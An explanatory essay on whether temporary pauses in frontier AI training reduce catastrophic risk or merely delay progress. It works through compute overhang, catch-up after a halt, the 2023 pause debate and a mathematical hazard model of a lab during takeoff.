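# Do temporary interruptions to frontier AI training change outcomes or only shift the schedule?

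## What stops in an interruption, and what could change as a result

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them through training, in which software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on an enormous body of examples. Training uses thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months. Many things can interrupt it, including hardware failures, a fire or earthquake that shuts a chip factory, a government order, or a developer's own decision. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on a stop in 2026 after a security breach.

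An interruption is a period when some or all frontier training stops but people expect it to resume. A pause is an interruption that someone chooses. Interruptions matter to AI safety because many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems, and because preventing one may take time. These researchers disagree about whether a stop of days or months provides any useful time or only delays the same events.

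### How a frontier model gets made

Researchers first test changes to a model's design or training method, often on small models because those need less computing power, and keep what helps. Other staff collect and clean the training data. Pretraining comes next. In this first major stage of building the model itself, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. During this stage, the training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which a run can restart.

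A newly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. A later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), improves it through trial, error and reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Developers alternate training with tests until the model meets their specification, then build it into a product and release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to training after pretraining and to extra computing when the model is used. So a lab that cannot start a new pretraining run can still improve the model it has.

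All of this uses chips and electricity. A developer's or country's installed compute is the total computing capacity it has running. OpenAI's grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In 2025, roughly half of it served customers and the rest went to research and training.

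Better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with less computation. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, with bigger training runs and more spending on data supplying the rest. Finding better algorithms takes both staff and chips, and AI models running on chips now do some of the staff's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anything that switches off the chips now also removes part of the workforce, which was not the case in 2021.

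### What keeps growing in the meantime

A crashed training run stops very little. Engineers find the fault and restart from the last checkpoint, and the lab loses the work since that save plus the time spent on diagnosis. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours rather than the two to three days it would normally have taken. Everything outside the affected jobs continues, including chip deliveries, research on new methods and the work of rival labs.

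If a lab misses a month of chip deliveries, its training runs can continue. Its compute stops growing for that month, but its staff can keep working on algorithms and data. The lasting effect depends on when later chips arrive. A lab whose compute quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, grows its compute by about 12 percent a month, so after the missed month it has about 11 percent less than planned. If later chips arrive on their original dates, the shortfall shrinks to less than 3 percent of the planned total after a year. If every later delivery is also a month late, the shortfall stays at about 11 percent for as long as that growth continues.

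Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so later batches of chips are much larger than a missing one. A lab that is short of chips can also try to rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute.

A halt to one lab's largest training run may leave most of that lab's research going. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax are 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Three companies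 is a small sample, and these are shares of spending, not of calculations performed. Still, a lab with a similar split would keep most of its experiments and could use the chips idled by the halt to run more.

Some algorithmic research could continue through small experiments while large training runs are paused. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. He doubts that compute caps alone would slow such work much. But some methods show their benefits only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers would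 undervalue such a method if they could test it only in small experiments, so part of the research would have to wait until large runs resumed.

A ban on all capability research would stop the experiments too. Which work could continue would depend on how the ban defined capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a deliberately broad definition for limits on compute, because they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through. They would allow narrowly defined safety research and product development, and they are not very concerned about how the rule treats work that needs hardly any computing.

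A complete ban on training does not stop the construction of chip factories, power stations and data centers unless it covers those as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economist's model of a frontier lab to work out the effect of the added compute. If compute doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original research path at the original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. It could also keep using half and go faster. The overhang is this unused capacity to advance quickly, which builds up while training is stopped.

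### Remaining delay

The length of an interruption is a poor measure of its effect on the schedule. A better measure is the remaining delay, which is how much later a lab reaches a milestone than it would have without the interruption. Suppose a lab is on course to reach some capability on June 1 when its training stops for three months. If it gets there on September 1, the remaining delay is three months. If it gets there on July 1, the remaining delay is one month, and the lab has made up the other two through catch-up, meaning faster progress after the interruption. The remaining delay could also exceed three months, for instance if key staff leave during the stop.

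A lab can reach one milestone late and the next on time, so Gan measures the delay at every level of capability and takes the largest. If a lab falls behind schedule in spring and recovers by autumn, a rival could still overtake it during the summer. Whether that happens depends on the lab's lead, meaning how many months ahead it was.

An interruption might not change the risk of a catastrophe. The same models could arrive in the same order, only later, with the world no better prepared for them. This is roughly what one would expect if safety research stopped along with everything else, or if developers spent the time on other things. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, names earning revenue from customers and safety research as the two main uses for the compute that a slowdown frees. If all of that compute went to customers, the pause would do little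 for the next model's safety.

The risk could also fall, even if the same model is eventually trained. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time, and that at each stage developers need enough of it to make sure the next stage's systems will not be disastrous. If a model arrives three months late, developers may have better methods for aligning, inspecting and testing it, and those methods would keep protecting later models. Software may also have fewer security holes, or a new law may be in force. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had benefits like these in mind when they asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

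How much an interruption matters depends on how much safety work gets done during it, and the usual amount is small. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Three extra months at that rate would help somewhat, but a lab could do far more by moving its idle research chips to safety work.

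An interruption could also raise the risk, because developers could squeeze the later work into less time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting AI progress and resuming it in a worse position looks like a blunder. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to build AI that surpasses humans, under many assumptions favors a brief pause just before full deployment, but warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Carlsmith supports restraint but lists overhangs among the ways it could backfire, because built-up progress could reach a society that has not adapted to it.

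This is why an interruption can matter even if the lab catches up to its original schedule. Suppose a lab pauses for six months and then makes nine months' progress in the next three. It is back on schedule, but the models it would have released one at a time over nine months now come out within three, if it releases the intermediate ones at all. Testers and regulators have much less time with each model than they would have had.

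### Hazard, and two ways it builds up

Comparing these possibilities requires adding up danger over time. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier months. The chance of getting through all twelve months is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. Gan uses the continuous version of this calculation, in which a hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over twelve months and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), again about 11 percent.

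Danger can build up with time or with progress, and Gan compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain. State hazard accrues for each month a model of a given capability exists, just as climbers are at risk every day they spend high up, even when they stay put, because the weather can turn. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, from training a stronger and less understood model, just as each new stretch of the climb is dangerous however long the climbers have rested. There is no step hazard during a pause, but existing models stay in use, and whatever danger they pose continues.

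In a hypothetical case, the model now in use carries a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month, and training its successor carries a one-time risk of 3 percent. A three-month pause without any safety progress adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk and leaves the 3 percent unchanged, so merely shifting the schedule makes things slightly worse. If safety research during the pause cuts the training risk by a third, it removes a full percentage point, which outweighs the added 0.6 points and makes the pause worthwhile.

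In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast, so compressing work into less time adds no danger of its own. Anyone who expects a rushed recovery to raise the risk must also assume that speed makes each step more dangerous, say because developers test each model less or because safety knowledge falls behind. That seems plausible, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

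### The missing comparison

Estimating the effect of an interruption means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If a lab pauses for a month and releases a model in the autumn, outsiders cannot know when the model would have come out without the pause. If progress then speeds up, the lab might be catching up or making an advance that was coming anyway.

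A current dispute over Anthropic's pace shows how hard it is to tell why progress sped up. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the company's internal data and acknowledged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025. People tend to credit the later speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks why it could not be the 2024 change reaching Anthropic a year late. If Anthropic had paused training in the summer of 2025, its rate of improvement would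 have doubled soon afterwards, and somebody would surely have attributed that to catch-up.

The effect on risk is even harder to measure than the effect on dates. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so nobody can compare how many occur with and without pauses. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may mean ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

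The remaining evidence comes from cases where it is easier to guess what would have happened without the interruption. A crashed training run is the best of these because its engineers know how fast it was going an hour earlier. Chip shortages and halted research in other fields involve longer gaps, closer to the length of the interruptions considered here, but the guesses are rougher.

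## The argument that progress catches up after a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no such pause followed. The idea also divided people who agreed that AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate held later that year among forecasters, activists and others worried about AI. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organizers could not find one who would defend a simple six-month pause.

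A common objection to the six-month pause, known as the overhang argument, was that labs would make up the lost progress in one jump afterward, so the pause would leave them roughly where they began, or somewhere worse.

### From a halt to a jump

Suppose a government forbids labs to train models larger than their existing ones, and the labs obey. Chip factories keep running, so each month the labs could buy more and better chips. Researchers keep finding training methods that need less computation, though perhaps a little more slowly because they have fewer large models to test them on. The labs cannot use these advances to train larger models while the ban lasts.

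When the ban ends, competing labs all have more chips and better methods than they used for their last models, so each starts the largest training run it can. The next model is much stronger than the last. Because nobody has built the models in between, safety researchers have not studied their failures and society has not had time to adjust to them. Astral Codex Ten argues that gradual progress is safer because developers can find and fix problems while systems are still relatively simple.

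The halt makes the step from one model to the next bigger, and the argument depends on how much bigger. The halt does not give a lab more compute than it would have had on the same date without the halt.

### The size of the jump

A lab's installed compute might double every six months, the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. After a halt of *d* days, the lab would have about 2^(*d*/182.5) times the compute it had at the start. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms also cut the training compute needed to reach the same capability to about a sixth each year. The table combines the two rates and assumes that algorithmic research continues at full speed during the halt, which favors the overhang argument.

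| Length of halt | More compute | Gain from algorithms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Six weeks | 17% | 23% | 44% |
| Six months | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4.9 times |
| One year | 4 times | 6 times | 24 times |

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The extra 17 percent of compute would hardly matter, because a lab could make its largest run 17 percent bigger in any ordinary week by taking chips from its experiments. If that run accounts for about a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest for OpenAI in 2024, the lab would have to move less than 2 percent of its research compute.

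AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which analyzes when slowing AI would speed up later progress, suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. On that scale, the overhang from extra compute is 0.02 after 11 days, 0.07 after six weeks and 0.6 after a year. Including algorithms raises the six-week figure to only 0.16 and the one-year figure to 1.4, which is a large increase. The overhang argument therefore has little force against pauses of days or weeks and requires a halt of many months.

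### Two conditions for a jump

AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or labs find a way around it, and only if progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

A limit could end suddenly if the law behind it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it in alarm at a foreign rival's advance. The Soviet satellite Sputnik caused similar alarm among Americans in 1957. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and advises anyone designing a limit to plan for what comes after it.

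One option is a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually. Suppose that after a year's halt a lab has four times its old compute and is still doubling it every six months. If the ceiling starts at the old level and doubles every three months, it will match the lab's compute after another year. During that year, the lab's largest runs grow at twice the usual rate, which is fast, but the lab still builds the intermediate models.

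Some current advocates of a pause also want a slow restart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he favors resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The restart might not be very gradual, since its speed would depend on China's pace.

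The other condition, that progress can return to where it would have been, is harder to judge. AI Impacts describes two extremes. Progress might follow an underlying curve, set by the available chips and knowledge, which a lab rejoins as soon as it resumes. Or progress might continue at its old rate, so that a three-month halt makes everything three months late. AI Impacts expects something in between but does not know where. It suggests imagining that someone had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the result would have been only slightly worse than GPT-4, a halted lab could probably jump ahead once it had the chips. If it would have been much worse, a lab could not skip the work done in the years between.

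The main reason to doubt that progress would fully catch up after a halt is that developers learn by iterating. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though it does not know how much better. That is plausible, but the example involves a tenfold increase in compute. After a one-year halt, the next run would be only four times larger than the last, an increase a competent lab might manage in one step. The need to iterate is therefore a better reason to doubt full catch-up after a halt of several years than after a one-year halt.

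AI progress also speeds up further progress. New models bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, generate training data and accelerate research. A halt delays all of this, so the trend a lab would be trying to rejoin is lower than it would have been without the halt. A frightening new model might, however, turn the public or the government against AI, and a halt would delay that reaction. AI Impacts thinks these feedback loops speed up progress on balance, which makes full catch-up less likely. New models probably speed up research more now than in 2023, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes.

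### Belrose's case that a pause backfires

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, thought a pause would do harm. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was partly because alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, need advanced models to experiment on. Earlier researchers, who lacked such models, had to theorize without experiments, and Belrose argued that their mistakes still confuse the field. During a pause, researchers could experiment only on the models already available.

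Her main example was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that Bostrom got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. One period in the history of a small field is not enough evidence to settle the question. It is also a poor guide to a pause today, because researchers would have the 2026 models to study instead of working from theory alone. Those models include three that, according to 机器之心, Anthropic has built but not released.

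Belrose also expected that political pressure to lift a pause would grow as countries outside it caught up, and that governments would find it hard to lift the pause gradually. If it ended suddenly, the jump in capabilities could lead to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from manageable to overwhelmingly capable too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. The overhang argument depends on a pause ending suddenly, and Belrose's prediction gives a reason to expect that.

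She also worried that the work would move to countries outside the pause. Labs inside the pausing countries could secretly rent computers abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety could emigrate. Governments that had not joined would try to attract AI investment. These problems don't depend on an overhang, so they would count against a pause even if the labs that obeyed never caught up. David Manheim, who supported regulation, answered that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims.

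Most of these dangers take time to develop. Few people would emigrate over a six-week pause, and a government could hardly build up an AI industry in that time. Belrose's case is much stronger against the long pauses that many people in the debate had in mind.

### Chip demand during a halt

A training halt could slow hardware progress, because chip makers invest according to the demand they expect. If labs cannot use more chips for training, they have less reason to order them, and manufacturers have less reason to build factories or develop the next generation of chips. Investors might also put less money into data centers, and fewer people might enter the field. Astral Codex Ten's version of the argument assumes that a six-month pause would not slow hardware progress at all. If it did, the overhang would be smaller than if hardware had kept improving at its earlier rate.

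Growth in compute could depend heavily on demand. From 2006 to 2021, graphics chip performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew about 1.3-fold a year. If installed compute grows fourfold a year, most of that growth, roughly threefold, must come from higher spending. Chip designers might keep improving their products through a halt, but labs and their investors could decide to spend less.

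A training halt might not reduce spending on compute by much. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute served customers, who would keep using its models during a halt. Factories and data centers take years to plan and build, so a halt of a few weeks that everyone expects to end would change very few orders. A lab might even buy extra compute for the restart. Lower demand could shrink the compute overhang considerably if investors expected a ban to last for years, but a short pause would lower demand too little to have much effect.

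The effect of an overhang also depends on how quickly labs could use it up. Many people who fear a jump already expect the last stretch before dangerous AI to be short, perhaps a year or two. An overhang shortens that stretch only if labs can use it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Even a lab in a hurry would need time to train and test its next model. And if the dangerous model would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause has delayed it.

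### Less help than expected, or actual harm

People use the word "overhang" to argue either that a pause helps less than it seems to, because labs recover some of the lost time, or that a pause leaves the world worse off than no pause at all. Evidence of catch-up directly supports the first conclusion but is not enough to establish the second, which is a stronger claim.

Suppose a pause lasts *D* months and the lab later makes up a fraction *c* of them. A dangerous model then arrives (1 − *c*)*D* months late. Safety researchers have had *D* extra months with the models that existed before the pause, but they have lost *cD* months with the newer ones that come after it. If a month with the newer models is worth 1 and a month with the older models is worth *v*, the net gain is

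*D* × (*v* − *c*).

So the pause helps if *v* is greater than *c*, and does harm if it is smaller.

If a lab pauses for six months and its older models are half as useful for safety research as newer ones, the pause is worth three months of research with newer models. If the lab then makes up two months of the delay, researchers lose two months with newer models and come out one month ahead. If it makes up four, they end up one month behind, even though the dangerous model still arrives two months late. A pause can therefore fail to help even when some of the delay remains, and partial catch-up doesn't prove that it did harm.

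The stronger conclusion depends on Belrose's point about weaker models. If the old models were just as useful to study as the new ones, *v* would be 1, and by this count researchers would lose nothing even if progress caught up completely. By the same calculation, it is better to pause late, when the existing models already resemble the dangerous ones. For much this reason, some participants in the 2023 debate proposed what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause, taken just before dangerous AI arrives, though it is hard to know when that will be.

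Nobody has measured *v* or *c*. The sum also leaves out danger from existing models, rivals who keep training, and any added danger from one large step. Formal models of a pause include some of these factors. Still, people who disagree about pauses could clarify their disagreement by saying which of the two numbers they dispute.

### What builds up if algorithms matter more than chips

The 2023 argument was mostly about hardware. By December 2026, Kaplan was arguing that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. According to 机器之心, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He also thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any one run. If so, unused chips may contribute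 less to an overhang than algorithmic progress does.

The "algorithmic progress" that would build up during a halt includes more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data, which may be the larger part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Staff can keep collecting and filtering data while no large model is training, although they need some test runs to find out which data helps.

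Whether those tests could continue depends on what the halt covers. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, so a ban on frontier-scale training would not affect research like theirs. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that labs under a pretraining limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

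Labs could also do more RL on the models they already have. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 did about equally well at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from RL. If a halt covered only pretraining, this kind of progress would continue and labs could release the improved models as they went, so those gains would not arrive in a jump when the halt ended.

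A broader halt would slow the research itself. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a halt stops only the final training runs and those use a tenth of research compute, moving the freed chips to experiments speeds up software progress by about 5 percent. If the halt leaves a lab with only a tenth of its research compute, progress falls to about 35 percent of its normal rate. A year of research then yields about a 1.9-fold gain instead of Epoch AI's sixfold. With no research compute, the formula gives no progress. These figures hold labor constant, which overstates the halted lab's progress because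 AI agents now do some of the research and need chips too.

Limits on research compute therefore leave labs less able to catch up afterwards than limits on large training runs do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from all capability research to customers and safety work. In their illustrative example, a lab starts out using 64 percent of its compute for capability research. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting that to 15 percent would roughly halve the rate of software progress. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

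Small experiments might miss some improvements, however. If Patel and Han's two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below the sixfold a year that Epoch AI finds in frontier models. Secret methods and RL could explain some of the gap, since Patel and Han tested only pretraining with public recipes and data. But some of it may come from scale-dependent methods like the one in Davidson's example, which researchers could not confirm until the halt ended. The first big run after the halt would then combine many changes that nobody had tried together at that scale. This would probably slow catch-up, and the new model would be harder to predict.

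Algorithmic progress would also weaken a compute ceiling while it was still in force. At the sixfold rate, a training run at the ceiling after one year would achieve what would have taken six times the compute at the start. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough to train dangerous models. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the ceiling to hold, but it also means that the ceiling acts more like a slowdown than a halt, with a smaller jump when it ends.

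## Mathematical models of a pause

The formula *D* × (*v* − *c*) counts months of safety research but leaves out the date of the pause and the danger from models already in use. Gan's model of a frontier lab includes both, so its results depend on when the lab pauses and how it uses its chips during the pause. Several of the inputs are guesses, but the equations show which guesses determine whether a pause helps.

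### Gan's equations

Gan models a single lab during what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. The period starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all software engineering work, and ends with an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start, in month 0, to 1 at the end, which the lab reaches in month 18 if there is no pause.

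Compute, *K*, grows exponentially whatever the lab does:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × e^(*Gt*).

Gan sets the growth rate *G* so that compute doubles every six months. The lab normally spends half of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. If *x* is the share for capability research, progress follows

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The square root builds in diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. The factor *φ*(*F*) represents how much the lab's own models help its researchers, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff period.

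Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)).

Here *s* is the share of compute used for safety research. At the usual 5 percent, the bracket equals 1 and the stock grows by *σ*, about 0.086 a month. Half of that growth comes from studying the models a lab has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. Returns diminish here too, so a paused lab that moves all its capability compute to safety raises the safety share elevenfold but learns only 2.16 times as fast.

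The hazard then depends on capability, speed and knowledge:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. The factor e^(−*S*) represents the protection from safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later hazard, and a month of safety research at the usual share cuts later hazard by 8.3 percent. In the main version of the model, this knowledge never goes out of date and works equally well against both kinds of hazard.

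Without a pause, the hazard adds up to 1.386 over the 18 months, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard comes after month 15.1, when capability passes the halfway mark.

### How much of a three-month halt remains

Gan does not calculate the effect of a three-month halt, but we can do so from the progress law. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every year. If we define research capacity as this square root and set it to 1 at month 0, it equals 2^(*t*/12) at month *t*.

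The factor *φ* depends only on how capable the lab's models are. The lab therefore reaches a given capability when its research capacity, added up over time, reaches a fixed total. Between months *a* and *b* it accumulates an amount proportional to

2^(*b*/12) − 2^(*a*/12).

A milestone due at month 18 requires 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83. If the lab halts for the first three months, it starts accumulating at month 3 and reaches the milestone when

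2^(*t*/12) − 2^(3/12) = 1.83

2^(*t*/12) = 1.83 + 1.19 = 3.02

*t* = 12 × log₂ 3.02 ≈ 19.1.

The remaining delay is about 1.1 months.

Now suppose the same halt runs from month 12 to month 15. The lab has already accumulated 2 − 1 = 1 and needs another 0.83 after it resumes:

2^(*t*/12) − 2^(15/12) = 0.83

2^(*t*/12) = 0.83 + 2.38 = 3.21

*t* = 12 × log₂ 3.21 ≈ 20.2.

This time about 2.2 months of delay remain. If compute also stops growing during the halt, the lab resumes with the same capacity it had when it stopped. Everything after the halt then happens three months late, including the milestone, which arrives at month 21.

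The lab catches up because it does the missed work later, when its research is faster. By month 18 its research capacity is 2.8 times what it was at the start, so it can do the three months of missed work in little more than one month. The example assumes that capability research stops completely during the halt, so the catch-up does not depend on ideas developed then. If staff kept finding better algorithms during that time, the lab would catch up further.

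The fraction of the halt that the lab makes up, *c*, therefore depends on when the halt occurs. It is about 0.63 for the early halt and 0.28 for the late one, because a halt just before the dangerous model leaves little time to catch up. By the earlier formula, an early pause is beneficial only if a month with the older models is worth more than 63 percent of a month with the newer ones. For a late pause, the threshold is 28 percent.

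The lab is also further behind along the way than the final delay of 1.1 months. After the early halt, a milestone due at month 6 is 2.2 months late, and one due at month 12 is 1.6 months late. Gan calculates that a year's pause at the start leaves a delay of 5.2 months at the end of the takeoff period, but the first milestones after the pause are almost a year late.

After a three-month halt, a lab could choose not to catch up and instead follow its original path exactly three months late. This would take 35 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, because the lab would have more compute by then, and the other 15 percent could go to safety research. A regulator that wants the whole delay to last could therefore limit research compute after the pause, and longer pauses would require tighter limits.

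### What a month of pause is worth

Gan next compares what a lab gains and loses by waiting. Suppose the lab pauses for a short time *d*, in months, and then continues along the path it would have followed anyway, at the same speed. There is no catch-up in this comparison. Three quantities matter:

- *A* is the hazard still ahead, added up to the end of the takeoff period.
- *w* is the hazard of standing still, meaning the state hazard of the current model after the protection from existing knowledge.
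- *m* is how much safety knowledge grows per month of pause.

The pause exposes the world to the current model for longer, which adds *w* × *d* to the cumulative hazard. It also adds *m* × *d* to safety knowledge. For a short pause, that cuts all later hazard by a fraction *m* × *d* and so saves *m* × *A* × *d*. The net saving per month is

*mA* − *w*.

A month's pause lowers the risk when *mA* − *w* is positive. At month 0, *m* is 0.0861, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so the value is 0.117. It falls as the takeoff proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9.

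The result also depends on how the lab uses its compute during the pause. The last column of the table is calculated from Gan's formula for longer pauses, which accounts for the hazard falling while the lab waits.

| Compute during the pause | Value of a month at the start | Turns negative at | Effect of a one-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0.057 | month 14.8 | 75% to 73.6% |
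| Safety keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | month 15.9 | 75% to 72.0% |
| Research compute moves to safety | 0.255 | month 16.7 | 75% to 68.4% |

At the start of the takeoff, the pause is more than four times as valuable if research compute moves to safety than if it all goes to customers. But moving it to safety postpones the date at which pausing becomes harmful by less than two months. Near the end of the takeoff, delay causes a loss of almost 0.60 a month and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so even very productive research cannot make up for that loss.

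This seems to conflict with the case for pausing late, when researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. Gan tests that case by letting safety research become three times as productive over the takeoff period. With this change alone, month 0 is still the best time to start a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety. If instead half of the safety knowledge goes out of date by the end, the best start moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces the probability of catastrophe only slightly, to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

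Under Gan's assumptions, early knowledge matters more than a modest improvement in research because it protects every later model. A much larger improvement could reverse this result.

### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan also considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing, with the hazards rescaled so that the risk without a pause is still 75 percent. If compute does not grow during the pause, it adds 12 months of the current model's state hazard and removes no hazard.

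If compute grows during the pause, the lab resumes with more chips, gets through the later stages faster, and so spends less time with the most dangerous models. A pause at month 0 adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. Even if nobody learns anything during the pause, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

The pause reduces risk only if it starts early. The time it saves later has about the same benefit whenever the pause starts, but the model on hold is steadily more dangerous the later that is. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and later pauses increase the risk. Starting at month 15 adds 7.7 points to the risk.

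Here, the catch-up that critics of pauses fear lowers the risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a related argument about technology in general. They argue that stagnation is not safe if a risky technology already exists, and that development can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they also point out that faster development means less time at each level of technology.

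Gan's equations make that last point easy to see. With no safety knowledge and no pauses, the total hazard is

∫ *h*(*F*) × (months spent per unit of capability) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*.

Going faster reduces the first integral, which is the accumulated state hazard, but does not change the second. Suppose one level of capability has a state hazard of 0.2 a month. Crossing it in three months adds 0.6 to the total, while crossing it in two adds 0.4.

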